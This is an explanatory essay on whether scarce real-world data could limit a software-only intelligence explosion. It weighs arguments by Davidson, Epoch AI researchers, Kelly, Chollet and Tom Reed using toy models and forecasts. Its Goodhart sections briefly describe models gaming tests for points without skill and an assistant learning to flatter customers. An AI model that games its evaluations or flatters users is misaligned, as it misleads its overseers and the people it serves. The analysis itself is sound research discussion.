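# Real-World Data as a Limit on a Software-Only Intelligence Explosion

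## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and where data enters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems and each advance brings the next one sooner. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. All the gains come from software, which here includes the design of the models, the methods and data for training them, and the programs around them. Some writers call this a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity.

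Forecasters distinguish a software-only explosion from other kinds because it could happen so quickly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares it with two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. A new chip factory takes years to build, while training a new leading model takes about three months.

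Software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, but the chips alone cannot produce records of how a new alloy behaves under load or how an experienced claims adjuster handles a suspicious file. Such real-world data can only come from physical experiments, people doing their jobs, or AI systems in use outside the laboratory. Sceptics of the software-only explosion argue that without this data, an AI could become brilliant at AI research but stay mediocre at most other things. Those who expect the explosion reply that a good enough learner would need little of it and could get it fast.

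### The feedback loop

In this debate, AI research means all the work of improving AI systems, including inventing algorithms, preparing training data and running experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the point when AI can do all of this work.

Training a model takes far more computing power, or compute, than running one copy of it. Once a company finishes training a model, it can therefore use the same machines to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that this number would probably be in the hundreds of thousands for a leading 2025 system, with each copy producing about ten words a second. If the company assigns the copies to AI research, they look for ways to get the same performance from less compute. When they find one, the company can use the same machines to run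 more copies or a more capable model, which then looks for further improvements.

The fact that easy discoveries come first works against this. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry doubled chip capacity about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and it kept up the pace only through enormous increases in labour and capital. Thorstad expects the productivity of AI research to fall too, whoever does it, because the problems become harder even for cleverer researchers.

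Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what determines which force is stronger. One AI researcher writes one "paper" a month, where each paper is a small, fixed amount of progress. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the first, and the outcome depends on how many more. The table follows two cases through three doublings.

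| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, so a workforce that has only doubled takes 1.5 times as long to write them. In the explosion, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers, and the doubled workforce finishes in three quarters of the time. The tipping point is when each doubling needs twice as many papers. Below that, the waiting times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite sum (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on comes to 8 months), at which point the toy model gives infinite progress. In reality, physical limits would take effect before then. Forecasters express the same condition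 with r, the returns to software research, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

This model doesn't include data. Its AI researchers need only time and chips to write a paper, and they can do every task in AI research from the start. The loop multiplies AI researchers, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether any of them could run a chemistry laboratory or close a company's accounts.

### How a model gets its abilities

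A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that together turn an input into an output. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes how they develop these abilities in stages.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. A language model learns to predict the next word. In doing so, it gains a broad grasp of what people have written and put online, which includes a great deal about programming but much less about, for example, the order in which a good mechanic checks a failing engine.

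Developers then train the model further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images, or demonstrations of a task done well. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone or something carrying out a task. Trajectories are often scarce even where finished work is plentiful, because people keep the final report and throw away the drafts.

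In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. A practice task with an automatic score is called an RL environment. RL can take a model beyond its examples because nobody has to know the best answer in advance, though there must be a way to recognise a good one. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether a drug prolongs life may take years.

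Developers can stretch the data they have by training on synthetic data, which an AI system produces, or by letting a model practise in a computer simulation. They also learn from deployment, when users and organisations outside the company use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers collecting user feedback and correcting faults found during use. Deployment data does not exist until a system is in use outside the company, which is a problem for an intelligence explosion that happens entirely inside a data centre.

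How much any of this matters depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. People are much more sample-efficient than current models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson's later essay on the objection, illustrates the gap with the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Besides the paper that introduced the idea, those models had millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code that used it in varied settings, while a graduate student can learn it from much less.

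Sample efficiency is a property of the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a trained model, and the algorithm is easy to confuse with the model. A network trained on chess is nearly useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it may produce an excellent Go player when run on Go. Transfer, the degree to which what works in one field also works in another, can therefore be poor for the trained model and good for the algorithm. Much of the disagreement about data arises because some people expect an explosion to improve the model and others expect it to improve the algorithm.

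### Three kinds of shortage, at three different times

"Not enough data" can describe several situations with different remedies. Davidson uses a classification that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is more of what the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** is better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Throwing out bad examples also raises it.
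- **Coverage** is data on skills that the collection lacks altogether. Davidson's examples are the operation of factory machines, and the steps of building a financial model in a spreadsheet when the existing data shows only finished spreadsheets.

Developers can use compute and ingenuity to improve the quantity and quality of their data to some extent without collecting more from the real world. Gaps in coverage are the hardest to fill this way, because a developer who has never seen a skill used has little to filter, imitate or check against.

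Davidson also divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI progress continues much as it has until AI matches people at AI research. The second is the explosion, when ability at AI research may rise much faster than other abilities. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of particular jobs. The claim that data will stop this progress is a different prediction in each phase, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

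**Before the explosion**, the prediction is that a lack of data will keep AI from becoming good enough at AI research to start the loop. Davidson thinks a serious delay is plausible. Code is abundant, but there is little data showing research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through RL carry over poorly from one task to the next, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of the job. Davidson was less cautious a year and a half earlier, writing with colleagues that AI laboratories could generate all the data needed to automate their own software work. The two views are compatible, because laboratories can produce this data in their own workplaces but may not have done so yet. A shortage at this stage would delay the explosion, but it gives no reason to think the loop would be weak once it began.

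**During the explosion**, the prediction is that the loop will fizzle. Suppose that, in the toy model, a shortage of data makes every doubling take 50% longer. The first three doublings in the accelerating case then take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months, and the end point moves from 8 months to 12. Progress is slower but still accelerates, which is the core of Davidson's reply about this phase. The same case would fizzle only if the burden of getting data grew by more than a third with every doubling, enough to push the factor of 1.5 above 2.

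A third possibility, between a constant extra burden and a growing one, is that each doubling also requires a fixed wait, say one month, for something that research cannot speed up, such as results from outside the data centre. The doublings then take 3, 2.5 and about 2.1 months, and they never take less than one month, however large the workforce becomes. Thorstad illustrates the general point with a computer program. If nine tenths of its parts can run faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. A fixed wait would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but a one-month wait would still permit nearly twelve doublings a year in the long run, an improvement of several thousandfold. A sceptic would therefore need to show that the wait is long as well as that it exists.

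**After the explosion**, the prediction is that an AI with superhuman skill at AI research will remain a novice at most other work, because its developer would have trained it on whatever helps AI research and would at first have no data on how people do most jobs. One can therefore accept an explosion in the second phase and still expect the third to take decades. The second phase can happen without the third only if AI research doesn't need the experience that the rest of the economy provides. The Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection also disputed that AI research can do without this experience.

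### Older forms of the objection

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". In the less often quoted pages around this passage, Good expected the machine to "learn from experience" through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He thought that getting its design right would take theory and experiment as well as speculation. He also imagined the machine improving itself by acquiring new equipment, so the intelligence explosion he described was not limited to software.

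Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, and he objects that solving them also takes experience. His essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, criticizes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has a working nanodevice a couple of days later. Kelly argues that no one can discover how a cell ages by reading and contemplating everything in print, because the necessary observations are not in print. He adds that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real process, and those checks can go no faster than the process itself. A second Technium essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, lists data, experience and creativity among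 the things thinkism leaves out.

Kelly's argument is strong where it applies, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. He granted that machines would probably surpass human intelligence, perhaps well before 2045, and that they would speed up science. His examples, such as ageing and nuclear fusion, concern knowledge that nobody has yet, but most jobs require knowledge that people already have. An AI company can collect that knowledge by recording people at work, without waiting for biological processes such as cell metabolism. Kelly also didn't consider AI research itself, whose experiments run on computers.

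François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published on 27 November 2017. The essay attributes the idea to a misunderstanding of what intelligence is and how self-improving systems behave, according to the summary on his website. Another of his 2017 essays, *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, is more relevant to data. It argues that the models of the time could adapt only to situations very close to their past data, whereas people can cope with radically new ones. In 2019, Thorstad reports, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it starts with and the experience it gets. By that definition, a system is not intelligent merely because it has learned a great deal from a great deal of data, and sample efficiency is close to being the same thing as intelligence.

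That definition also leaves room for the opposing view, since an explosion that raised sample efficiency would remove the weakness Chollet pointed to. The main dispute is whether an explosion could raise sample efficiency from inside a data centre. If so, the data for most work might take months to gather. Otherwise, fast progress in AI research might take years or decades to become broad capability, one occupation at a time.

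## The Epoch AI argument: research needs experiments and data as well as thought

Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI, such as how fast companies add computing power. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then on its staff, argued on economic grounds against a software-only explosion in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025). They expected AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, and economic growth to speed up greatly as a result, but they doubted that this would begin with automated researchers improving AI inside a data centre.

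Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expressed the same view through a comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). He said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and the growth came from all these changes together. The comparison does not explain why AI software in particular should have to wait for the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett's answer is that research needs experiments and data as well as thought.

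### Thought and experiments

Earlier work at Epoch AI had estimated how quickly new ideas in software get harder to find. Erdil and Barnett wrote that, on those estimates, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But AI research also needs data, by which they mostly mean the results of experiments run on computers. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher needs enough chips to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two.

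They also assume that thought and experimental results are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. In the Patel interview, Erdil gave the example of an army with excellent leaders but only a hundred soldiers, which would achieve little. On this view, a company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test, and progress would have to wait for more chips. AI could speed up the supply of chips, but only by working throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in the industries that supply it.

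How soon extra thought stops helping depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough thought can always make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress however much thought is added. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, they wrote, a software-only explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

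In the explosive case of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the first four doublings of software efficiency take 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 months. Suppose that writing a paper takes experiments as well as researchers, that the two matter equally at the start, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7. Doubling only the number of researchers then raises output by about 38%, and the four doublings take 2, 2.2, 2.5 and about 3 months. Progress slows down instead of speeding up, even though the research problems are just as hard as in the explosive case.

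Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that there is little evidence that AI research works like this. They pointed out that among the fields of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software has improved by roughly 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that AI did much the same until the deep learning era, when both accelerated. He added that important new algorithms tend to come from companies with many chips, and that some of the most important algorithms, including the Transformer, made better use of chips.

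All of this fits the idea that experiments matter, but a boom in AI spending would produce the same pattern even if they mattered little, because companies that buy more chips also hire more researchers. Patel objected that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a company can also waste its chips through bad management. On the survey, he said that one researcher with few chips can still use the discoveries of others who have many, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has thirty times less compute. His reply is fair, but the lack of such a case also means that nobody has direct evidence for a strong bottleneck.

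Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is that people have already automated a lot of research without causing an explosion. Software libraries spare scientists much of their programming, and machines do much of the handling in laboratories, yet the benefits have been marginal. This suggests that the tasks within research are complements. If a machine does half of a scientist's job, the other half still takes just as long. The intelligence explosion, however, would start when AI can do every task in AI research, so it would not have to wait for human work. It would still have to wait for experiments, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the history of automation is not direct evidence about those.

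### Why AI research may be unlike manufacturing

Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where he calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software-only explosion. He calculates that an elasticity of about 0.7 would cap AI software progress at around six times its present speed, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. He finds any cap below ten times implausible, because researchers that good could design better experiments, stop the failures early, tune every piece of code and run experiments at a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low cap.

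Davidson's doubts about the estimate borrowed from economics are easier to check. Economists often make such estimates where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also count workers without accounting for how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise when labour or capital becomes more plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

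A reader's comment under the essay argues from history that compute and human labour are easier to substitute for each other than the manufacturing figure suggests. Compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-millionfold in thirteen years, and human labour at the frontier of AI research perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two were as hard to substitute as that figure suggests, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now, but companies still pay heavily for both.

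Davidson's most important point is that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. Once software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the toy model, researchers and experiments then double together, and the waiting times shrink as they did originally.

The sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, wrote that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in May 2025 that the algorithms that most improve large models take the most compute to find and validate. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten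 years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet progress hasn't slowed. He thinks a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after software has improved a few hundred- or thousandfold.

Erdil and Barnett's article appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, did not share their conclusion and later argued that the existing data cannot settle the question. Central estimates of r, the returns to software research, are above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. One simple adjustment for the need for compute divides the estimates by three, which puts them all below the threshold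 of 1. In an attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between thought and compute from AI companies' spending, the two looked like good substitutes when all research compute was counted, but like very strong complements when only near-frontier experiments were.

Ho and Whitfill therefore called for experiments on research itself. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. It could also test how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, that could make an explosion less likely, though AI systems can also improve data by filtering it or building practice tasks.

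Erdil was less confident than the March article might suggest. In April, Erdil called the arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong" and put the chance of one at about 10%. This was the chance that, within ten years, AI algorithms would progress ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of compute no more than doubled. Erdil also thought an explosion about as likely as not if the arguments failed. Assuming an explosion is very unlikely if the arguments hold, the two estimates imply roughly a 20% chance that they fail. The remaining 80% is high for arguments Erdil considered not very strong.

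Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software gain within a year worth at least 100,000 times more training compute. If software normally improves three- to fourfold a year, ten times that speed would mean an annual gain of between 60,000-fold and a millionfold, so the two forecasts concern similar speeds. The probabilities are still hard to compare, because Erdil's forecast requires that speed for only a few months, but his 10% also allows for the possibility that AI takes more than ten years to automate research, while Davidson's estimate applies once AI has done so. Davidson found it hard to tell whether he and Epoch AI disagreed about the overall conclusion.

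### Broad automation first

In most of the March article, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI's value will come mainly from doing ordinary work instead. They call the result a "general automation explosion". They were answering the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to present faster science as AI's main benefit. They calculate that public and private research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Investment in equipment and other capital accounted for about half, and better management, the spread of knowledge and learning on the job for much of the rest. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour.

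They also expect ordinary work to be automated before research, because research takes more than reasoning. To show this, they took a medical scientist's tasks from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged which ones an AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, which for them includes writing, coding and mathematics. The list below shortens the tasks and keeps the survey's importance ratings.

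| Importance | Task | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
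| 77 | Study health and physiology | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases arise and spread | No |
| 70 | Use microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment | No |
| 67 | Confer on health standards and public health programmes | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and other researchers | Yes |

Six of the fourteen tasks passed, including only one of the top five. Some of the eight that failed involve physical work, such as preparing tissue. Planning a study is mostly desk work, but it failed because Erdil and Barnett count long projects and coordination with other people as more than abstract reasoning. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of twelve research occupations, and the results also showed a lot of physical work.

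The example is a poor one for a software-only explosion, because the loop needs AI to take over only AI research, and AI researchers don't handle tissue. In April, Erdil made a more relevant argument, that AI research shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general, because real workplaces are messy in ways that are missed when the job is described as coding and reasoning. Erdil had told Patel that the research tasks in AI tests are compact and have a clear score, while actual researchers work in very large code bases with vague instructions. Besiroglu added that models were poor at predicting which research directions would lead to later discoveries.

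The figures on economic value also don't show which work AI will do first, because an AI company can use its models for its own research even if the world would gain more from having them do accounting. Critics of the article gave several reasons to expect companies to start with research. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so they would be worth replacing even while AI workers were still expensive to run. AI companies know this job better than any other and have records of it. Mistakes also matter less in research, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, and few regulations restrict the work.

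By late 2026 there was some evidence about the order. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that engineers had to keep coding agents on "a very short leash". That is no longer true of software work whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026) raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. In August 2026, people still chose the research goals and validated the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

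Progress on messier work has been harder to establish. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes trials in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. AI has fully automated neither AI development nor shopkeeping, but it has so far gone further with AI development, which isn't the order Erdil and Barnett expected.

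Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts in an Epoch AI podcast, where Erdil said that AI companies' revenue and progress in mathematics had both exceeded the predictions he made in 2023. Erdil's median estimate was that economic growth would first stay above 5% for a couple of years in about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasts, including Erdil's and Besiroglu's, and notes that Besiroglu was one of the few forecasters to move to a later date between 2023 and 2025.

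### From experimental results to real-world data

In their March article, Erdil and Barnett treat a shortage of data as, in practice, a shortage of chips. They write of using "experimental compute to generate data", and their remedy is to make more GPUs, the chips that train AI models. An AI company could meet that need without learning how people do jobs such as claims adjusting.

Erdil made the claim about the outside world a month later, naming "experimental compute and real-world data" as the main reasons to doubt a software-only explosion. The April essay barely develops the point about data, giving no example of what is missing and no estimate of how long it would take to collect. Erdil argues only that compute and data must grow alongside research effort, and that a fast-growing world economy could make this happen but AI researchers in a single data centre could not.

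When Patel suggested that a very capable AI could build its own city of robot factories and laboratories in the desert, Erdil replied that today's models draw on a huge stock of data that the whole economy has put on the internet over about thirty years. He said it would be very difficult to train a leading model on only 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). New abilities may need similar stocks of data, and he argued that the most efficient way to build them would be to deploy AI widely and learn from its use. ChatGPT already does this on a small scale when it shows users two answers and lets them choose the better one.

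Erdil argued only that broad deployment is more efficient, so a developer might still reach its goal without it. The feedback loop could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as a city in the desert. Ruling out a software-only explosion requires a stronger claim, because a company in a race might accept an inefficient method if it were quick.

In one respect, though, a shortage of real-world data would be harder to get around than a shortage of chips. Davidson's best reply about chips was that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Better software doesn't shorten a working day or increase the number of claims adjusters handle in a year. It can help only by learning more from each record or by using substitute data. Besiroglu proposed a relevant test, in which an AI would have to finish a newly released computer game with no guides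 or discussions of it to learn from. He told Patel that success would be a substantial reason to change his mind, because it would show that an AI can carry out a long task in a setting it has never seen.

Erdil and Besiroglu have since left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, where Barnett works with them, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize sells RL environments that imitate real work to the leading AI companies. Its founders and Patel, who invested in it, therefore profit if those companies believe they are short of practice data. The environments also offer a way around part of Erdil's argument, because an AI company can buy practice at a job for its models before any customer lets them do it. But somebody has to know the work well enough to build the tasks and tell good results from bad ones.

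## Tom Reed's argument: most of the needed data does not exist before deployment

Telling good results from bad ones is the central problem in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an essay by Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He doubts that this would quickly lead to an AI that outperforms people at everything. In his view, AI researchers in a data centre, largely separated from the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design a killer drone the size of a mosquito or manage one of America's largest companies. His argument has five steps:

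1. An AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, and even a perfect learner gets nothing from nothing.
4. Simulation and synthetic data can't fix it either. AI researchers can't score attempts at a task they don't understand, and some data comes into being only when people in a market make choices.
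5. Broad capability therefore has to wait until companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

An AI that skipped deployment would keep raising its test scores and seem to approach superintelligence, but the improvement would not carry over to the real world. Reed calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

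The first four steps don't quite establish the fifth. They imply that an AI needs contact with real tasks, but deployment is only one way to get it. Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. But he argues that this would also take a lot of time and money, so progress would still depend on how fast the company could get involved in the real economy. This claim is weaker than his original one, because a company can pay for recordings without waiting for customers to adopt its product.

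### How much practice a skill takes

Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven AI abilities are. He writes that few people in 2016 would have predicted an AI that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but couldn't come close to practising law and kept losing at tic-tac-toe. He thinks this unevenness reflects the training data, so he expects it to outlast the automation of AI research. He also cites Mechanize's account of its business, in which one engineer spends a week building an RL environment to correct one failure. He admits that what models learn through RL may transfer between tasks better than this suggests, but thinks AI companies would have shown it by now.

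In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner argument that led him to a similar view. A biologist's recent work had included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because someone would have to build a training pipeline for the way that laboratory prepares its slides and then another for its next small task, while a new employee could learn each task from a colleague's explanation.

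Patel put numbers on the difference in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as many. Larger models learn more from the same data, so one might hope that size alone would close the gap. Patel checked this against the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size N and the amount of training data D:

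error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about four fifths of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.8 times larger without raising the error. Because the exponent is small, the model could reach the same error with between eight and nine times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Larger models of the present kind would therefore close very little of the gap.

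For today's learning algorithms, these figures support the first step of Reed's argument. They are weak evidence about the algorithms that an intelligence explosion might produce, and human learning proves that much better algorithms are possible.

### Writing about a task and records of doing it

The internet has plenty of advice about the card game Dominion, and a language model can learn from it to write persuasively about strategy. But according to Reed, Anthropic's model Claude isn't great at Dominion, because its training taught it to produce advice that looks good rather than to find strategies that win. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. He also doubts that a model able to predict every word of a political biography would make a successful president.

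Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing programming data. He thinks AI is in this position today for most other tasks.

The distinction is sound, but Reed's games are poor examples of why deployment is needed. The rules of Dominion and tic-tac-toe are public, so a program can play against itself any number of times and count the wins. A model that plays badly lacks practice that its developer could have supplied without deploying it.

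Most jobs have no such rules, so the third step depends on whether there is really no relevant data. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would let a learner that needs a million examples manage with a thousand, but no gain is enough for a learner that has none. Reed writes that for most tasks of interest the data "does not exist at all", then adds that it at least doesn't exist in a form companies can readily use. These are very different situations. An insurer's old claims files exist, even if no AI company has them. Perhaps nobody has recorded how an experienced adjuster reads a file, but adjusters do it every day and could be filmed. Successes are impossible to record only for tasks nobody has ever done, such as curing Alzheimer's, and even then the failed drug trials are informative.

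Collecting data on existing jobs could be fast. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. Four months of this would give an AI more than 300 years of experience of each job. He says this would be possible if everyone cooperated. He expects skills specific to one position to take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

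Reed discusses a similar plan with the news site Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and helping the AI when it gets stuck. He suspects that the AI company would first need months of recordings, that its first attempt wouldn't work, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years. That is plausible, but it implies that the data would be slow to gather and use, not that it would be unavailable, and several years is much less than the decades some sceptics expect.

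One reader of Reed's essay also questioned its emphasis on deployment, writing that AI companies seem to get more of their task-specific data from working directly with experts than from customers' use of their products. If so, an AI could learn to do much of the economy's work before most of the economy had adopted it, and could still surprise the world.

### Scoring without an outside check

Even a perfect simulation of a job would be of little use without a way to score attempts at it. Reed imagines a future Claude trying to make its successor better at being president of the United States. Claude's only evidence of progress is a test of presidential skill, and a higher score might mean only that the successor has become better at the test. The logical endpoint of this argument, which Reed credits to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that the only informative test of an AI restaurateur is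 to have it open and run a real restaurant. Will Pearson had raised a similar worry in March 2025, in a comment on Forethought's report about automating AI research. He predicted that software would run into Goodhart's law unless people evaluated it.

Reed cites SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI fixes real bugs in open-source programs. According to Reed, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He infers that AI developers can raise the scores without producing any more code that maintainers would use.

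The figure doesn't support that inference. Suppose the graders accept 40% of one model's solutions and 80% of its successor's, and maintainers would reject half of the accepted ones in both cases. The share of usable solutions then rises from 20% to 40%. Both scores overstate that share, but it still doubles, as the scores do. Reed would need evidence that maintainers reject a growing share of the accepted solutions as scores rise.

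In a simple example of the mild form of Goodhart's law, a model's score is the sum of its real skill and an error peculiar to the test, such as extra points for tidy-looking answers. If skill and error are independent and vary in the same way among the candidate models, a model that scores ten points above average will typically have five points more skill and five points more error. A developer who always keeps the top scorer therefore makes real progress, but only half as much as the scores suggest. A Goodhart singularity requires the severe form, in which, at high scores, a higher score no longer indicates more skill because models find ways to gain points that require no skill. This is more likely the harder developers optimise, and an intelligence explosion would involve a great deal of optimisation.

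Deployment wouldn't remove the problem either. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that errors in training guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective, however well developers specify it. Reed treats customers, voters and profit as the tests that matter. These can provide better targets than laboratory tests, but they are still imperfect measures. An assistant that learns from customers' approval may learn to flatter them, and a company can raise this year's profit by neglecting its machines.

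A little outside data can also be enough to check a simulation. One reader, replying to Reed, described training an AI on a task that needed slow input from the real world. To save time, the reader had the AI write a rough simulation, tested it against the few real measurements available, and then trained the AI in it. This worked, although the reader cautioned that the task was far from cutting-edge research. Another reader doubted that such methods would help much in science, since nobody can yet simulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Both could be right, because a simulation can be good enough to teach a particular task while leaving out most of what happens in an animal.

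### Data that people create by choosing

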